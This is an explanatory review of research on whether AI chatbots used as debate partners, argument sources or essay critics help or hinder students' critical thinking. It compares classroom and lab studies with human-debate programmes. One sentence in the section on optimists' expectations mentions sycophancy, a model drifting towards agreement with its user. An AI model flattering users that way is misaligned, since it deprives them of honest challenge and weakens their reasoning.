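# Do language models strengthen or weaken critical thinking in debate? What studies of AI debate partners and tutors show

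## What debate is meant to train and how studies measure it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write arguments for either side of almost any contested question. Students use them to find material for essays and to rehearse for debates, and many people talk through political and moral questions with them. Researchers in education, psychology and computer science want to know how this affects people's reasoning. Someone who argues with a model might get better at weighing opposing views, or might leave the weighing to the model.

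Whether language models strengthen or weaken critical thinking in debate seems to depend on how much of the arguing people still do themselves. Finding and testing arguments is probably what trains the skill, and users skip that work when a model gives them finished arguments. They still do it when the model raises objections and leaves them to answer. Few experiments run for long, so there is still limited evidence that arguing with such a model builds lasting skill. A chatbot can also change people's opinions on an issue without improving how they reason about it.

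### One motion, three replies

Critical thinking means judging claims by examining the reasons and evidence for them, the assumptions underneath them and the alternatives. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, the rival definitions are versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, whose work the entry cites, sees critical thinking more as a practice of putting forward arguments and responding to other people's than as an individual ability. On that view, debating is itself a way of thinking critically. The entry also reports that teaching improves critical thinking, particularly when the teaching includes dialogue.

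Suppose a class debates whether the city should make public transport free. Ana supports this because free buses would help people on low wages get to work. Ben objects that the city needs the fare money to run more buses, and that people without cars would rather have a frequent bus than a free one.

Ana could reply that free buses would also cut traffic and clean the air. Both points may be true, but neither answers Ben's objection. She could instead argue that the city would lose less than Ben supposes, because fares bring in little once it has paid for ticket machines and inspectors. To do that, she has to work out what Ben's argument depends on. Or she could concede that Ben is right about routes where the buses are already full, since a free ticket doesn't help someone who can't get on. She would then propose free travel outside the rush hour first, and more only if the city replaces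 the lost income. She would still favour free transport, but with a condition she took from Ben.

Dialectical reasoning means considering the opposing view, answering it, and qualifying or revising one's own position in response. Ana's rebuttal does part of this, and her qualified concession does all of it. Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn describe an earlier analysis by the researcher Leitão, in which the most successful exchanges move from a claim to a counter-claim to a reply that combines the earlier ideas. If Ben's objection were plainly wrong, though, Ana should rebut it and concede nothing, because a concession is not better merely for being milder. A researcher who counts concessions in essays is therefore measuring a habit of considering the other side, not whether each concession was deserved.

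Ana's one-sided reply is an example of myside bias, also called confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, believe and produce arguments mainly for what one already thinks. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed many ways of measuring the bias and concluded that its size has very little relation to intelligence. Young people seem to neglect the other side more than adults do, but *Coordinating own and other perspectives in argument*, a study of adolescents and adults, traced part of this neglect to inattention. The adolescents could address the opposing position when the researchers explicitly asked them to. That is a good reason to expect an opponent to help, since an opponent prompts a debater to address the other side.

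### Evidence from debate between people

In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, Kuhn and Crowell (2011) tested the idea over three years at a public middle school in the northeastern United States. The students were 11 or 12 at the start, and the school had sorted them into three classes matched on gender, ethnicity and test scores. The researchers picked two classes at random to learn by debating (48 students in the main analysis) and used the third, with 23 students, for comparison. All three classes met twice a week for 50 minutes.

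The debating classes spent about 13 sessions on each topic and covered four topics a year, among them home schooling and China's one-child policy. Students chose a side and first worked in groups with others who had chosen it, ranking their reasons and guessing what the other side would say. Then they argued in pairs by typed chat against six opposing pairs, one per session. The transcript stayed on the screen. While they waited for an answer, each pair filled in a sheet about an argument in the exchange, noting how someone might counter it and whether it could be stronger. Each topic ended with a whole-class debate, a debriefing with points for good moves, and an individual essay. The comparison class discussed similar issues with a teacher and wrote about 14 essays a year, compared with 4 in the debating classes.

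For the test, students wrote alone about questions that neither programme had taught. One question, whether experienced teachers should earn more than new ones, was asked four times over the three years. At the start, 35% of each group criticised the position they opposed. After three years, 79% of the debaters did so, compared with 29% of the comparison class. About 30% of the debaters also gave a point for the opposing side or against their own, which nobody in the comparison class did. A second question, on assisted dying, was asked only at the end, so students could not have benefited from practice on it. On that question, 73% of the debaters criticised the opposing position, compared with 29% of the comparison class. The debaters also wanted more evidence. When asked what they would like to know about teachers' pay before arguing, they listed 4.2 questions on average, and the comparison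 class listed 0.3. Results were similar for the next year's intake after two years.

This is strong evidence of its kind, because the students showed the skill alone, on new topics, with no opponent to prompt them. But the study covered only three classes in one school, so a difference between teachers or class moods could be mistaken for an effect of debate. The programme also combined many things (partners, evidence cards, coaches, reflection sheets), and Kuhn and Crowell say that nobody has yet identified which parts work. Two details are relevant to chatbots. The gains came slowly, and the gap in the average number of opposing-side criticisms became statistically reliable only at the end of the second year. Kuhn and Crowell also cite work by Shaenfield in which students who argued without a partner on their own side gained less, and a student alone with a chatbot usually has no such partner.

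*Interscholastic policy debate promotes critical thinking and college-going* (Schueler and Larned, 2023) is a much larger study of competitive debate. It uses ten years of records on 3,515 students who joined debate teams in Boston's public schools. In policy debate, teams of two spend a school year on one topic, such as immigration. At tournaments, they argue for or against a policy proposal and cross-examine their opponents. Debaters volunteer, and they start with better reading scores than classmates who never join, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate debate's benefits. Schueler and Larned instead compared each debater's years on the team with the same student's years off it.

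Students' reading scores were higher in the years they debated by 13% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), or about two-thirds of a normal year's learning. In *Resolved* (2024), their account for general readers, Schueler and Larned add that scores rose more on comprehension and analysis questions (10%) than on grammar and vocabulary questions (6%). The weakest readers gained the most, 24% compared with 10% for the strongest. Debaters were also more likely than similar students at schools without a team to finish high school (80% vs. 68%) and go on to college (53% vs. 41%).

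Comparing students with themselves controls for factors that stay the same, such as family background, but not for those that change from year to year. A student who joins the team in the year she starts to take school seriously would improve even if debate had no effect. Schueler and Larned answer that such a student should also improve in mathematics, where the gain was small, at about 6% of a standard deviation. Even so, part of the reading gain could come from the same general improvement. The 36% figure for five years of debating is based on 14 students. Schueler and Larned concede that selection may explain some or all of the graduation and college results.

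The Boston study used a state reading exam, which includes some analysis of arguments but never asks a student to answer an objection. Schueler and Larned call for later research with better measures of critical thinking and argument. Kuhn and Crowell had such a measure and chose classes at random, but they studied few students, while the Boston study had thousands. Both studies found benefits, so it is reasonable to believe that sustained debate between people trains reasoning, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

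### Two expectations about models

Debate of this sort takes opponents, coaches and time. The Boston league spends about $1,360 a year on each student. A chatbot costs little and can argue either side for as long as a student wants. Expectations differ on whether it will replace the opponent or the student's own thinking.

Pessimists worry about cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do thinking one would otherwise do oneself. Kuhn and Crowell's students spent weeks anticipating objections, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for the best objections to free buses gets a good list in seconds without having to anticipate any. The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argues more generally that learning comes from mental work, which is usually effortful, and that AI removes the effort. Zhang (2026) reported his remarks in *Will AI Weaken Students' Critical Thinking?*, published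 in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Zhang also describes a 2024 experiment in which secondary-school students solved more mathematics problems with a ChatGPT-like tool but, once the tool was removed, did worse than students who had never used it. Its researchers warn against concluding that AI always harms learning, and practising mathematics is quite different from debating.

Surveys point the same way, but their evidence is weaker. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that among 299 science and engineering students, those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework, though a survey cannot show which came first. *The AI Challenge* (Watson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,057 US faculty members that the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University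 ran in autumn 2025. In it, 90% expected generative AI to diminish students' critical thinking, and 66% expected it to do so "a lot". However, about 61% thought AI would improve learning by tailoring it to the student, and the question-by-question results from Elon University and AAC&U show that 40% thought it would help students write more clearly and persuasively. The two organisations call the survey non-scientific, so the figures describe the people who answered and not American faculty in general. The survey also recorded what faculty expected and did not test students.

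The optimists think the trouble lies in how companies design chatbots. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) propose that models be designed to argue with their users. The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a critics' name for language models that describes them as stringing likely words together without understanding them. Posing as a child, Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. It supplied a strategy without asking the child's age or reason for wanting the phone, and it offered no argument against the purchase.

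Musi and colleagues' alternative divides the conversation among four parrot characters. The "Socratic" parrot questions the user's starting points, the "Cynical" one rebuts, the "Eclectic" one offers other perspectives, and the "Aristotelian" one points out weak reasoning and fallacies. The researchers gave these instructions to three models of the time. When the child said that all the other children had new phones, Claude's Aristotelian parrot identified an appeal to popularity and asked what a newer phone would do for the child's education or safety.

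Musi and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the idea on users. Their sample dialogues also show how hard it is to leave the work to the user. In the ChatGPT version, the Eclectic parrot uses a question to suggest that the child look for benefits to education or communication, because these might make a stronger case. This gives the child the argument, even though it is phrased as a question.

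In *Arguing for AI in the Classroom*, an opinion piece in Education Next, business-school professor Christos Makridis proposes that AI question students before class and help teachers assemble counterarguments, so that schools without a debate team could still hold debates. He insists that the software must not crowd out argument with classmates, and that teachers should base debates on vetted material because models make mistakes.

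Sycophancy could undermine the plan, because a model that tends to drift towards agreement with its user is a weak opponent. So could reluctance to do the exercise. Zhang reports that Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found some students unwilling to use AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning. Explaining took longer, and they preferred ChatGPT, which simply answered.

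Pessimists and optimists agree that debate trains students through the effort it demands. They disagree about whether a model's objections can prompt the same effort as a classmate's, and whether students will tolerate them. Experiments can settle both questions if they measure the right outcomes, but opinion surveys cannot.

### What researchers measure

The easiest thing to measure is stance, the position a person reports on a question, usually as a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If Ana's support for free transport drops from 9 to 6 after she talks to a chatbot, her stance has changed, but the score doesn't show whether she weighed a good objection or gave in to confident wording. If she had weighed the objection carefully and rejected it, her score would have stayed the same. Confidence, or how sure she is, is separate and can fall while her stance stays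 the same. Some experiments also ask how people feel about those on the other side. Ana might come to like people on Ben's side more without being able to state their best argument.

Argument quality is a closer measure of reasoning. Graders, who ideally don't know which group each writer was in, score essays for reasons, evidence, rebuttals and concessions, much as Kuhn and Crowell did. But if students use a chatbot while writing, their scores partly reflect the chatbot's work.

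Many studies ask people whether they learned anything. Their answers help show whether students will keep using a tool, but are poor evidence of skill. Zhang cites research from 2021 in which people who had searched Google mistook what they found for their own knowledge and overestimated how well they would do without the internet. In another study, of young people in the Philippines, 63% were confident they could spot fake news, but only 26% could. A chatbot that makes arguing feel easy could also lead people to overestimate their skill.

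The remaining measure is a test without AI, which shows whether people learned a skill or only did better with the model's help. The best version comes after a delay and uses an unfamiliar topic. Kuhn and Crowell's essay test used an unfamiliar topic, assisted dying.

### Control groups and effect sizes

Suppose students practise with a debating chatbot for a month and then write better essays. They might have improved anyway, from ordinary lessons or from having seen the test before. A control group that takes the same tests without using the chatbot shows how much students improve without it. Random assignment matters because students who volunteer for extra debate practice differ from those who do not.

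Even with a good control group, a study may not show why chatbot users do better. The cause might be the objections, extra time on the topic, or the novelty of the chatbot. To separate these, researchers use an active control, a group that also uses a chatbot, but one without the feature under test. If the feature is rebuttal, the active control group discusses free buses with a chatbot that never rebuts. Kuhn and Crowell's comparison class served a similar purpose without computers, since it also spent its lessons on contested issues and wrote more than the debate class.

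Researchers measure the difference between two groups by dividing the gap between their average scores by the spread of scores. This is the effect size, written *d*. On the assisted-dying essay, the debaters made an average of 1.17 criticisms of the opposing view and the comparison class made 0.36, a gap of 0.81. The spread was about 0.92, calculated from the test statistic that Kuhn and Crowell report, so *d* was 0.81 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.88. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this is a large effect. The reading gain in Boston had an effect size of 0.13.

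The sevenfold difference in effect does not show that Kuhn and Crowell's programme was seven times as good as Boston's, because they counted the kind of argument their students had practised, and effects on a closely matched measure nearly always look bigger than effects on a general exam. With only 88 students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, and that range does not account for classmates influencing one another. Small samples can also hide real effects. A simple experiment needs more than 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Boston's, so a trial with 40 students per group that finds "no difference" between two chatbots has not ruled out a gain worth two-thirds of a school year.

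## ChatGPT as a source of arguments and ideas for students

The simplest way to use a chatbot in a debate is to ask it for arguments. Ana could type in Ben's objection about lost fares and have several rebuttals before he finished speaking, which would probably strengthen her side's case. It is harder to find out whether she would argue better next time, because her speech doesn't show which ideas were her own. Researchers have watched students debate while using ChatGPT and graded work that students wrote with its help. In a few experiments, they also took the model away and tested the students again.

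### Three classroom debates with ChatGPT

*Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency* (Zhang, Sun and An, 2025) followed 22 students on a design history course at a university in Shenzhen, China, through three debates over four weeks. The students debated whether ornament is a crime (a claim that goes back to the architect Adolf Loos), whether public taste or professional judgement drives contemporary design, and whether design is a luxury or a real help in hard times. In each round, two randomly chosen teams of five debated while the others watched and voted. Teams had ten minutes to prepare and five to present their arguments, followed by 25 minutes of cross-examination and closing speeches.

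Each team could use ChatGPT on one laptop. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 over the newer GPT-4 because it answered faster. They recorded the debates, collected the chat logs and interviewed every student for about half an hour.

Over the three debates, the teams sent ChatGPT 59 messages, or about ten per team in each debate. Some teams had already chosen a line of attack and asked ChatGPT to turn keywords, such as "vanity" and "class division", into full arguments. Others first described a historical setting or asked it to speak as a historical figure. During cross-examination, students typed in the other side's point and asked for a rebuttal. One asked ChatGPT to refute the claim that necklaces and bracelets create inequality for people with disabilities. The same student asked how to define the terms of the third motion to favor their own side.

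When students ask ChatGPT for a rebuttal, it does the work that Kuhn and Crowell's middle-school students practised for three years. It does much less of their work if they ask only for an example to support a point they have already thought of.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 640 words and took a couple of minutes to read, so teams under time pressure divided the work. One student ran the laptop, typed in teammates' questions and passed on the useful parts of the answers, often through a group chat. Others searched social media for real examples or took notes for the closing speech. The student at the laptop tended to become the centre of the team because nobody else had seen all the answers. One student in this role found it hard to think through an answer while teammates kept asking new questions.

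Some students used passages from ChatGPT's answers directly as their own arguments, while others picked out a few points and looked for better examples to support them. One student said that their team criticised ChatGPT's opinions first and that this strengthened the team's own views. Another said that the answers settled disagreements within their team because everybody assumed they made sense. The first team was practising the judgement that debate is meant to train, while the second lost a chance to practise it.

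ChatGPT helped beginners most clearly with the form of debate. One student said that the team had little idea how to structure an argument, and that ChatGPT listed the whole process, including what the other side might say. It also got silent teams talking, since even its absurd suggestions gave them something to discuss. Students reluctant to bother a teacher felt free to ask it anything.

But students also described thinking less. One said that ChatGPT gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase". Another said that the team was concentrating on ChatGPT's text when it should have been listening for weaknesses in its opponents' arguments, and that its opening and closing speeches came almost entirely from ChatGPT. Teams that built on ChatGPT's framework tended to resist new ideas because their theory already felt complete. Several students felt little ownership of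 the result, and one felt guilty about it.

ChatGPT gave wrong answers about who had said a quotation or which era something came from, and one student said that the team came to trust it less and rely more on their own thinking. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes, which might give students less reason to check its answers.

This qualitative study describes how students used ChatGPT and what they noticed about it. It had no control group and did not test students' reasoning before or after, so it cannot show whether they would have reasoned better without ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues go further than this evidence allows, writing that ChatGPT supports students' critical thinking and that the format protected learning because ChatGPT advised the debaters rather than taking part in the debate. That is hard to reconcile with students reading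 its text aloud as their speeches. The researchers do acknowledge that the sample was small, that ChatGPT was a novelty and that students may have behaved differently because they knew someone was observing them.

### The Bocconi trial

A much larger trial at Bocconi University in Milan did have a control group. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*, studied 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes of an introductory management course. They randomly assigned whole classes to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), take a short training in causal reasoning, do both, or do neither.

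The training was a game with 12 two-option questions, worked examples and feedback. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link works (the mechanism), and say when it would fail (falsifiability). For comparison, the other classes played the same game without instruction or feedback.

All the students then wrote a recommendation of up to 180 words on how the university's merchandise shop could get more alumni to know about it and use it. A student might propose a discount for alumni on the anniversary of their graduation. A student who had learned from the training would add that an anniversary makes people nostalgic and more willing to buy, and that the plan will fail if alumni don't read the university's emails.

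Twenty master's students graded the proposals from 1 to 5 on how well they would achieve the two marketing goals, with three graders per proposal. The researchers also scored the reasoning in each proposal and measured how many ideas it contained and how far these differed from other students' ideas. The table compares each group with the students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training. SD stands for standard deviation.

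| Outcome | ChatGPT only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade (1 to 5) | +0.86 points | No gain, perhaps a slight loss | About the same as ChatGPT only |
| Clear chain of causes and effects | +0.45 SD | +0.15 SD | About +1.1 SD |
| Explaining why the idea would work | No clear gain | +0.55 SD | More than training only |
| Saying when the idea would fail | No clear gain | +0.85 SD | Slightly more than training only |
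| Number of ideas | More than +0.5 SD | Smaller gain | At least as many as ChatGPT only |
| Difference from other students' ideas | No clear change | Clear gain | About the same as training only |

The gain in grades was large compared with the average of 2.09 without ChatGPT or training. ChatGPT also brought the proposals closer to those of three people who knew the subject: a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an experienced alumnus. Students with ChatGPT wrote clearer, more orderly arguments, but they were no better than the control group at explaining why an idea should work or when it would not.

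Adding the training to ChatGPT did not raise grades further, but it did improve students' reasoning. Students with both wrote the clearest chains of cause and effect and kept the habits the training had taught. Their ideas were as varied as those of students who had only the training. ChatGPT did not make proposals more alike, which is a common worry, but it didn't make them more varied either.

The training failed to raise grades partly because of how the proposals were graded. Among proposals that were similar in other respects, those that explained mechanisms or named conditions for failure received lower marks, as did those with unusual ideas. But in debate, saying when one's plan would fail is often the start of a good answer to an objection, as in Ana's concession about full buses. Graders using a marketing rubric had no reason to reward such concessions, and ChatGPT alone did not lead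 students to make more of them.

Although the trial included 1,053 students, each condition covered only three or four classes, so one unusual class could shift the results more than that number suggests. The researchers told the trained students to use what they had learned, and the students wrote their proposals straight after the game. The trial therefore shows that students can apply a lesson they have just learned while they have access to ChatGPT, but not that the lesson lasts. No one tested the students later without ChatGPT, and Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether students gained knowledge or only obtained a better text.

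OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was closely involved in the study, which Bocconi University describes as growing out of a collaboration with the company. Two of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, another worked there while contributing to the paper, and a fourth was a paid contractor. The researchers registered their design in advance, and the AEA RCT Registry entry, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, lists four OpenAI investigators. Registration makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, and the paper reports that ChatGPT added nothing to some kinds of reasoning.

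OpenAI's public summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), goes further than the evidence. OpenAI says that students weren't simply handing their assignments over to ChatGPT, because they still had to choose what to ask and what to keep. But the experiment did not trace how students reached their answers, so some may have done little more than paste in the question. OpenAI does concede that teachers can now learn less from a polished final answer about what a student understands.

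The task also had no opposing side, since students proposed ways to promote a shop and nobody argued that the university should not promote it. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT helps beginners produce a fuller and better-ordered case, but it did not test how they would defend that case against an opponent.

### Adding a model's arguments to a discussion

*Integration of Chat-GPT Usage in Language Learning Model to Improve Argumentation Skills* (Nusivera, Hikmat and Ghani, 2025) compared two groups of 175 university students in Indonesia who debated social, political and economic topics. One group used ChatGPT to form opinions, find alternative views when discussion stalled and generate feedback on classmates' arguments, while the other debated in the conventional way. The researchers report that the ChatGPT group improved more in argumentation, critical thinking and understanding of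 complex ideas.

This would be directly relevant evidence, because both groups debated and only one had ChatGPT. However, the study is a quasi-experiment, meaning that it compares groups without random assignment. The description of the procedure does not make clear how students were placed in each group or whether they could use ChatGPT in the final test.

The published figures contain errors too. The table of participants lists 345 native speakers of Indonesian in a group of 175. The test comparing the groups' starting scores is reported with 95 degrees of freedom, but a sample of this size should give 348. The reported test statistic is 0.80, but the averages and spreads in the same table give about 1.3. The corrected statistic still shows no reliable difference at the start, so these errors do not prove the conclusion wrong, but they make it unwise to rely on the size of the reported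 gains.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two better-controlled experiments on a language-model bot that supplies arguments one at a time. British adults, 1,786 in the first experiment and 2,611 in the second, spent ten minutes in online groups of four or five discussing whether health care should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of relevant arguments with help from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot checked which of these nobody had mentioned, picked one at random and posted it with a short explanation, beginning "Have you considered". Control groups had no bot.

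Groups with the bot made more distinct arguments, averaging 16.2 in the first experiment compared with 14.7 in the control groups. In the second, the control groups averaged 15.4, compared with 17.4 for groups whose bot appeared as a moderator and 16.6 for those whose bot appeared as an AI moderator. These are increases of about 8 to 13%. Telling people that the moderator was an AI did not significantly change the effect. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, it helped in the first experiment but not reliably in the second.

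The researchers left the bot's own messages out of the count, but they did count its arguments when a person repeated or responded to them. The bot posted three new arguments per discussion and the groups gained one or two, so the whole increase could have come from people taking up the bot's arguments. Vuk and colleagues say the bot may also have prompted new ideas, and they give an exchange that seems to show this, but their design cannot separate the two explanations.

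Participants noticed the new arguments, yet they did not rate the discussion as any more open to a wide range of viewpoints. This question did not measure whether the participants themselves had become more open-minded. Several groups with a bot also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well. In the second experiment, participants with a bot felt that people had less opportunity to contribute, although they contributed about as evenly as the control groups. The bot chose its points without regard to what people were discussing, and the researchers suspect that this interrupted their exchanges. The experiments had no later test, so they do not show whether anyone learned to look for missing arguments.

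### After the model is gone

The best-known study to test students without AI is a secondary-school mathematics experiment, which Zhang's newspaper article on Willingham also describes. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) split nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three practice groups. One used a plain GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and the third had only their books and notes.

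During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, but they scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. The researchers concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

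This is a clear case of cognitive offloading. It is also a reason to be cautious about the Bocconi grades, because students can improve a lot while they have the tool and do worse once it is gone. But a mathematics problem usually has one answer that a student can copy, while a debater who copies an argument must still use it against an opponent who responds.

The wider evidence on learning is mixed. In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect well. AI seems more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, although neither use helps consistently. The review relies heavily on papers that have not been peer reviewed, and few of the studies ran long enough to show lasting gains.

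Some studies in the review used tasks closer to debate than mathematics is. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students research a scientific question for 20 minutes, using either ChatGPT or Google, and then write a recommendation. Those with ChatGPT found the work less demanding, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker. This seems to contradict the Bocconi result, but the studies used different models and tasks and judged the writing differently, and it is difficult to say which difference matters most.

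Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 55 people to write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83% of the chatbot users could not quote anything from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. The sample is small, and quoting tests memory rather than reasoning. Still, a debater who can't remember her own case will struggle when an opponent questions it. In Barcaui's (2025) study of 85 Brazilian business students, those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for those who used traditional resources, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

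The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to rooms where AI was allowed or forbidden. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay analysing the topic. On a knowledge test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, students from the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a small to medium effect of 0.27. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

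The quality of students' essays hardly changed while they had AI. A week later, when everyone wrote a second essay without it, those who had used AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, although Walker and colleagues note that overall quality did not improve. Students with AI had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which may explain why they knew more.

Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to separate students who had mainly asked for explanations from those who had mainly asked for text. Those who asked for explanations kept their gains on the knowledge test. Students who had ChatGPT draft for them produced better essays on the day but lost this advantage once they wrote alone. Because students chose how to use ChatGPT, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic. The comparison is therefore only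 suggestive evidence about which use helps.

Access to a chatbot does not always lead students to skip the reading. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to use a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after some independent reading, or a textbook with a tutor available throughout. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, students with a tutor did better than those with the textbook alone, and unrestricted access worked best. This is evidence against the claim that AI necessarily weakens effort, though the students were studying economics for an exam and did not have to argue for anything.

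### A better case and a better debater

If Ana gives a strong speech about free buses using a case from ChatGPT, the judge can tell that the case is strong but learns much less about what she can do. Ben might then ask how much of the network's income comes from fares, and to answer him Ana would need to know what her rebuttal depended on. If ChatGPT supplied the rebuttal and she never worked this out, she could ask it again, but she would have no answer in a debate without a laptop.

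Students can sometimes reasonably get material from a chatbot, because debaters need facts. Kuhn and Crowell's programme also gave its students evidence cards, but it gave them weeks to work on each topic. The Shenzhen teams had ten minutes to prepare, which left little time to examine a long answer before using it. ChatGPT might do less harm, or some good, for a student who has a week to look for flaws in its suggestions.

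The results from Contractor and Reyes suggest that if Ana asked ChatGPT to explain how cities pay for public transport, she would probably remember some of the explanation and argue better as a result. If she asked it for three replies to Ben, she would miss the practice of finding them herself. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because the students in their study wrote essays and never had to answer an opponent.

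The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *The Difference Between Generic AI and AI Designed for Dialogue* (2026) makes a similar inference from the mathematics experiment. The institute, which runs workshops on talking across disagreement, argues that students who never struggle to find a charitable reading of an opposing view will not learn to do it alone. It also warns that practice with AI can make students more confident without making them more skilled. Both claims are plausible, and Bastani and colleagues' students were overconfident, but an analogy with algebra cannot show that the claims hold for debate. The institute proposes a tool that withholds answers.

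None of these experiments gave students ChatGPT as a source of arguments for several debates and then had them debate a new motion alone. A convincing test would also include a group that prepared with a search engine. Graders would count how often students answered the strongest objection and qualified their own position when they should. About 64 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, but the test would need more students if it assigned whole classes to groups, as the Bocconi researchers did.

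## A semester of answering a model's criticism

A student can write her own case and ask a model to attack it, instead of asking the model to write the case. The model does what Ben did in the bus debate, and she has to decide how to respond to its objections. Oppenheimer, Cash and Connell Pensky of Carnegie Mellon University tried this for a semester with 154 students on an introductory social science course, and describe it in *You've Got AI Friend in Me* (2025).

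The students wrote an argumentative essay, had a language model critique it, and revised it. They could work a criticism into their argument or argue against it. They went through this process several times, so the researchers could compare early essays with late ones.

The students' argumentative writing improved over the semester, even when the researchers judged the drafts written before the students asked for a critique. Those drafts matter more than the revised essays, which partly reflect the model's advice. The students had perhaps begun to criticise their own arguments, for example by looking for the obvious objection before anyone raised it.

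Still, this falls short of a test without AI, because unsupervised students can consult a chatbot before the assignment calls for one. The students also got better at writing prompts and more confident about working with models, so undeclared help could have contributed more to late essays than to early ones. They enjoyed the work too, unlike the reluctant students Yan described.

### Practice, teaching and time

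According to the study's preprint, working with the models improved the students' writing. The design can't show this, because there was no comparison group of students who worked without a model. Over the same months, the students practised by writing several argumentative essays, attended the course and probably others that set essays, and may have learned what the graders liked. Any of these could have made their later essays better than their early ones without a model's help.

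But practice doesn't always help. Kuhn and Crowell's comparison class wrote far more essays than the debaters and still got no better at criticising the opposing side. Those students were much younger, but their result is still a reason not to assume that the Carnegie Mellon students would have improved anyway.

To find out whether a semester of answering a model's criticism helps students, a researcher could randomly assign students on one course to three groups that write the same essays on the same schedule. One group would answer a model's criticism, one would answer a classmate's, and one would spend the same time revising without criticism. At the end, all the students would write about a new topic in a supervised room without AI, and graders would mark the essays without knowing who had been in which group. Comparing the students who answered a model with those who revised alone would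 show whether the criticism helped more than practice alone, and comparing them with those who answered classmates would show whether a model's criticism helped more than a classmate's.

The nearest comparison comes from a business ethics course at the same university. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Derek Leben, who taught the course in autumn 2024, randomly assigned 83 students to debate with a customised version of ChatGPT and 86 to debate with classmates. All had drafted a paper using an ethical theory to defend a policy. The ChatGPT group asked the chatbot for objections from the theory they had used and from rival theories, then argued with it about them. The others got objections from classmates and debated with them. Everyone revised the paper, and later did the same with a second one.

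Both groups argued better in the second paper than in the first, and they improved by about the same amount. Researchers studying only the ChatGPT group could easily have credited its improvement to ChatGPT. Across both papers, students who debated with classmates made stronger arguments than the ChatGPT group by about a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the reported test statistic), but the groups used evidence equally well. The university's teaching centre suggests that ChatGPT's answers, which ran to several paragraphs, may have been harder to use than classmates' spoken comments.

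Every student in Leben's experiment received objections, so ChatGPT and the classmates may both have helped, or practice and teaching may have produced the whole gain. Graders marked only the final versions, which students had revised after the debate, so the scores don't show what either group could do alone.

A larger study the following spring had results more favorable to AI. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Impacts of Generative AI as a “Feedback Partner” on Students’ Writing*, 424 students in 28 first-year writing courses got comments on an essay from either two classmates or Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, then revised it without AI. The researchers assigned whole courses to each kind of feedback. Essays improved in every group. Only one Copilot group improved reliably more than the students who got classmates' comments, and its members had rewritten their opening paragraphs and gone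 back to Copilot for more comments. That extra round of revising could explain the advantage even if Copilot's comments were no better than a classmate's. Students rated classmates' comments as more useful and reported using about 70% of them, compared with 63% of Copilot's.

### Accepting an edit and answering an objection

The source of the criticism made little difference in these two studies. How students must use the criticism may matter more, and Oppenheimer and colleagues let them use it in two quite different ways.

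Suppose Ana's essay claims that schools should ban phones all day because pupils concentrate better without them. The model comments that some pupils need their phones for medical reasons, such as tracking blood sugar, and suggests adding "except where a pupil has a medical need". Ana pastes this in, which improves her essay and takes her ten seconds.

Another of the model's objections is that a ban stops pupils from learning to control their own phone use. This objection comes with no suggested rewording, and Ana decides to answer it. She first has to work out how it affects her argument. Pupils may still concentrate better during a ban, but she has left out a possible drawback. She then has to judge whether the drawback is real. Pupils still have their phones in the evenings and at weekends, so they get plenty of chances to practise self-control, and six hours without a phone may make little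 difference.

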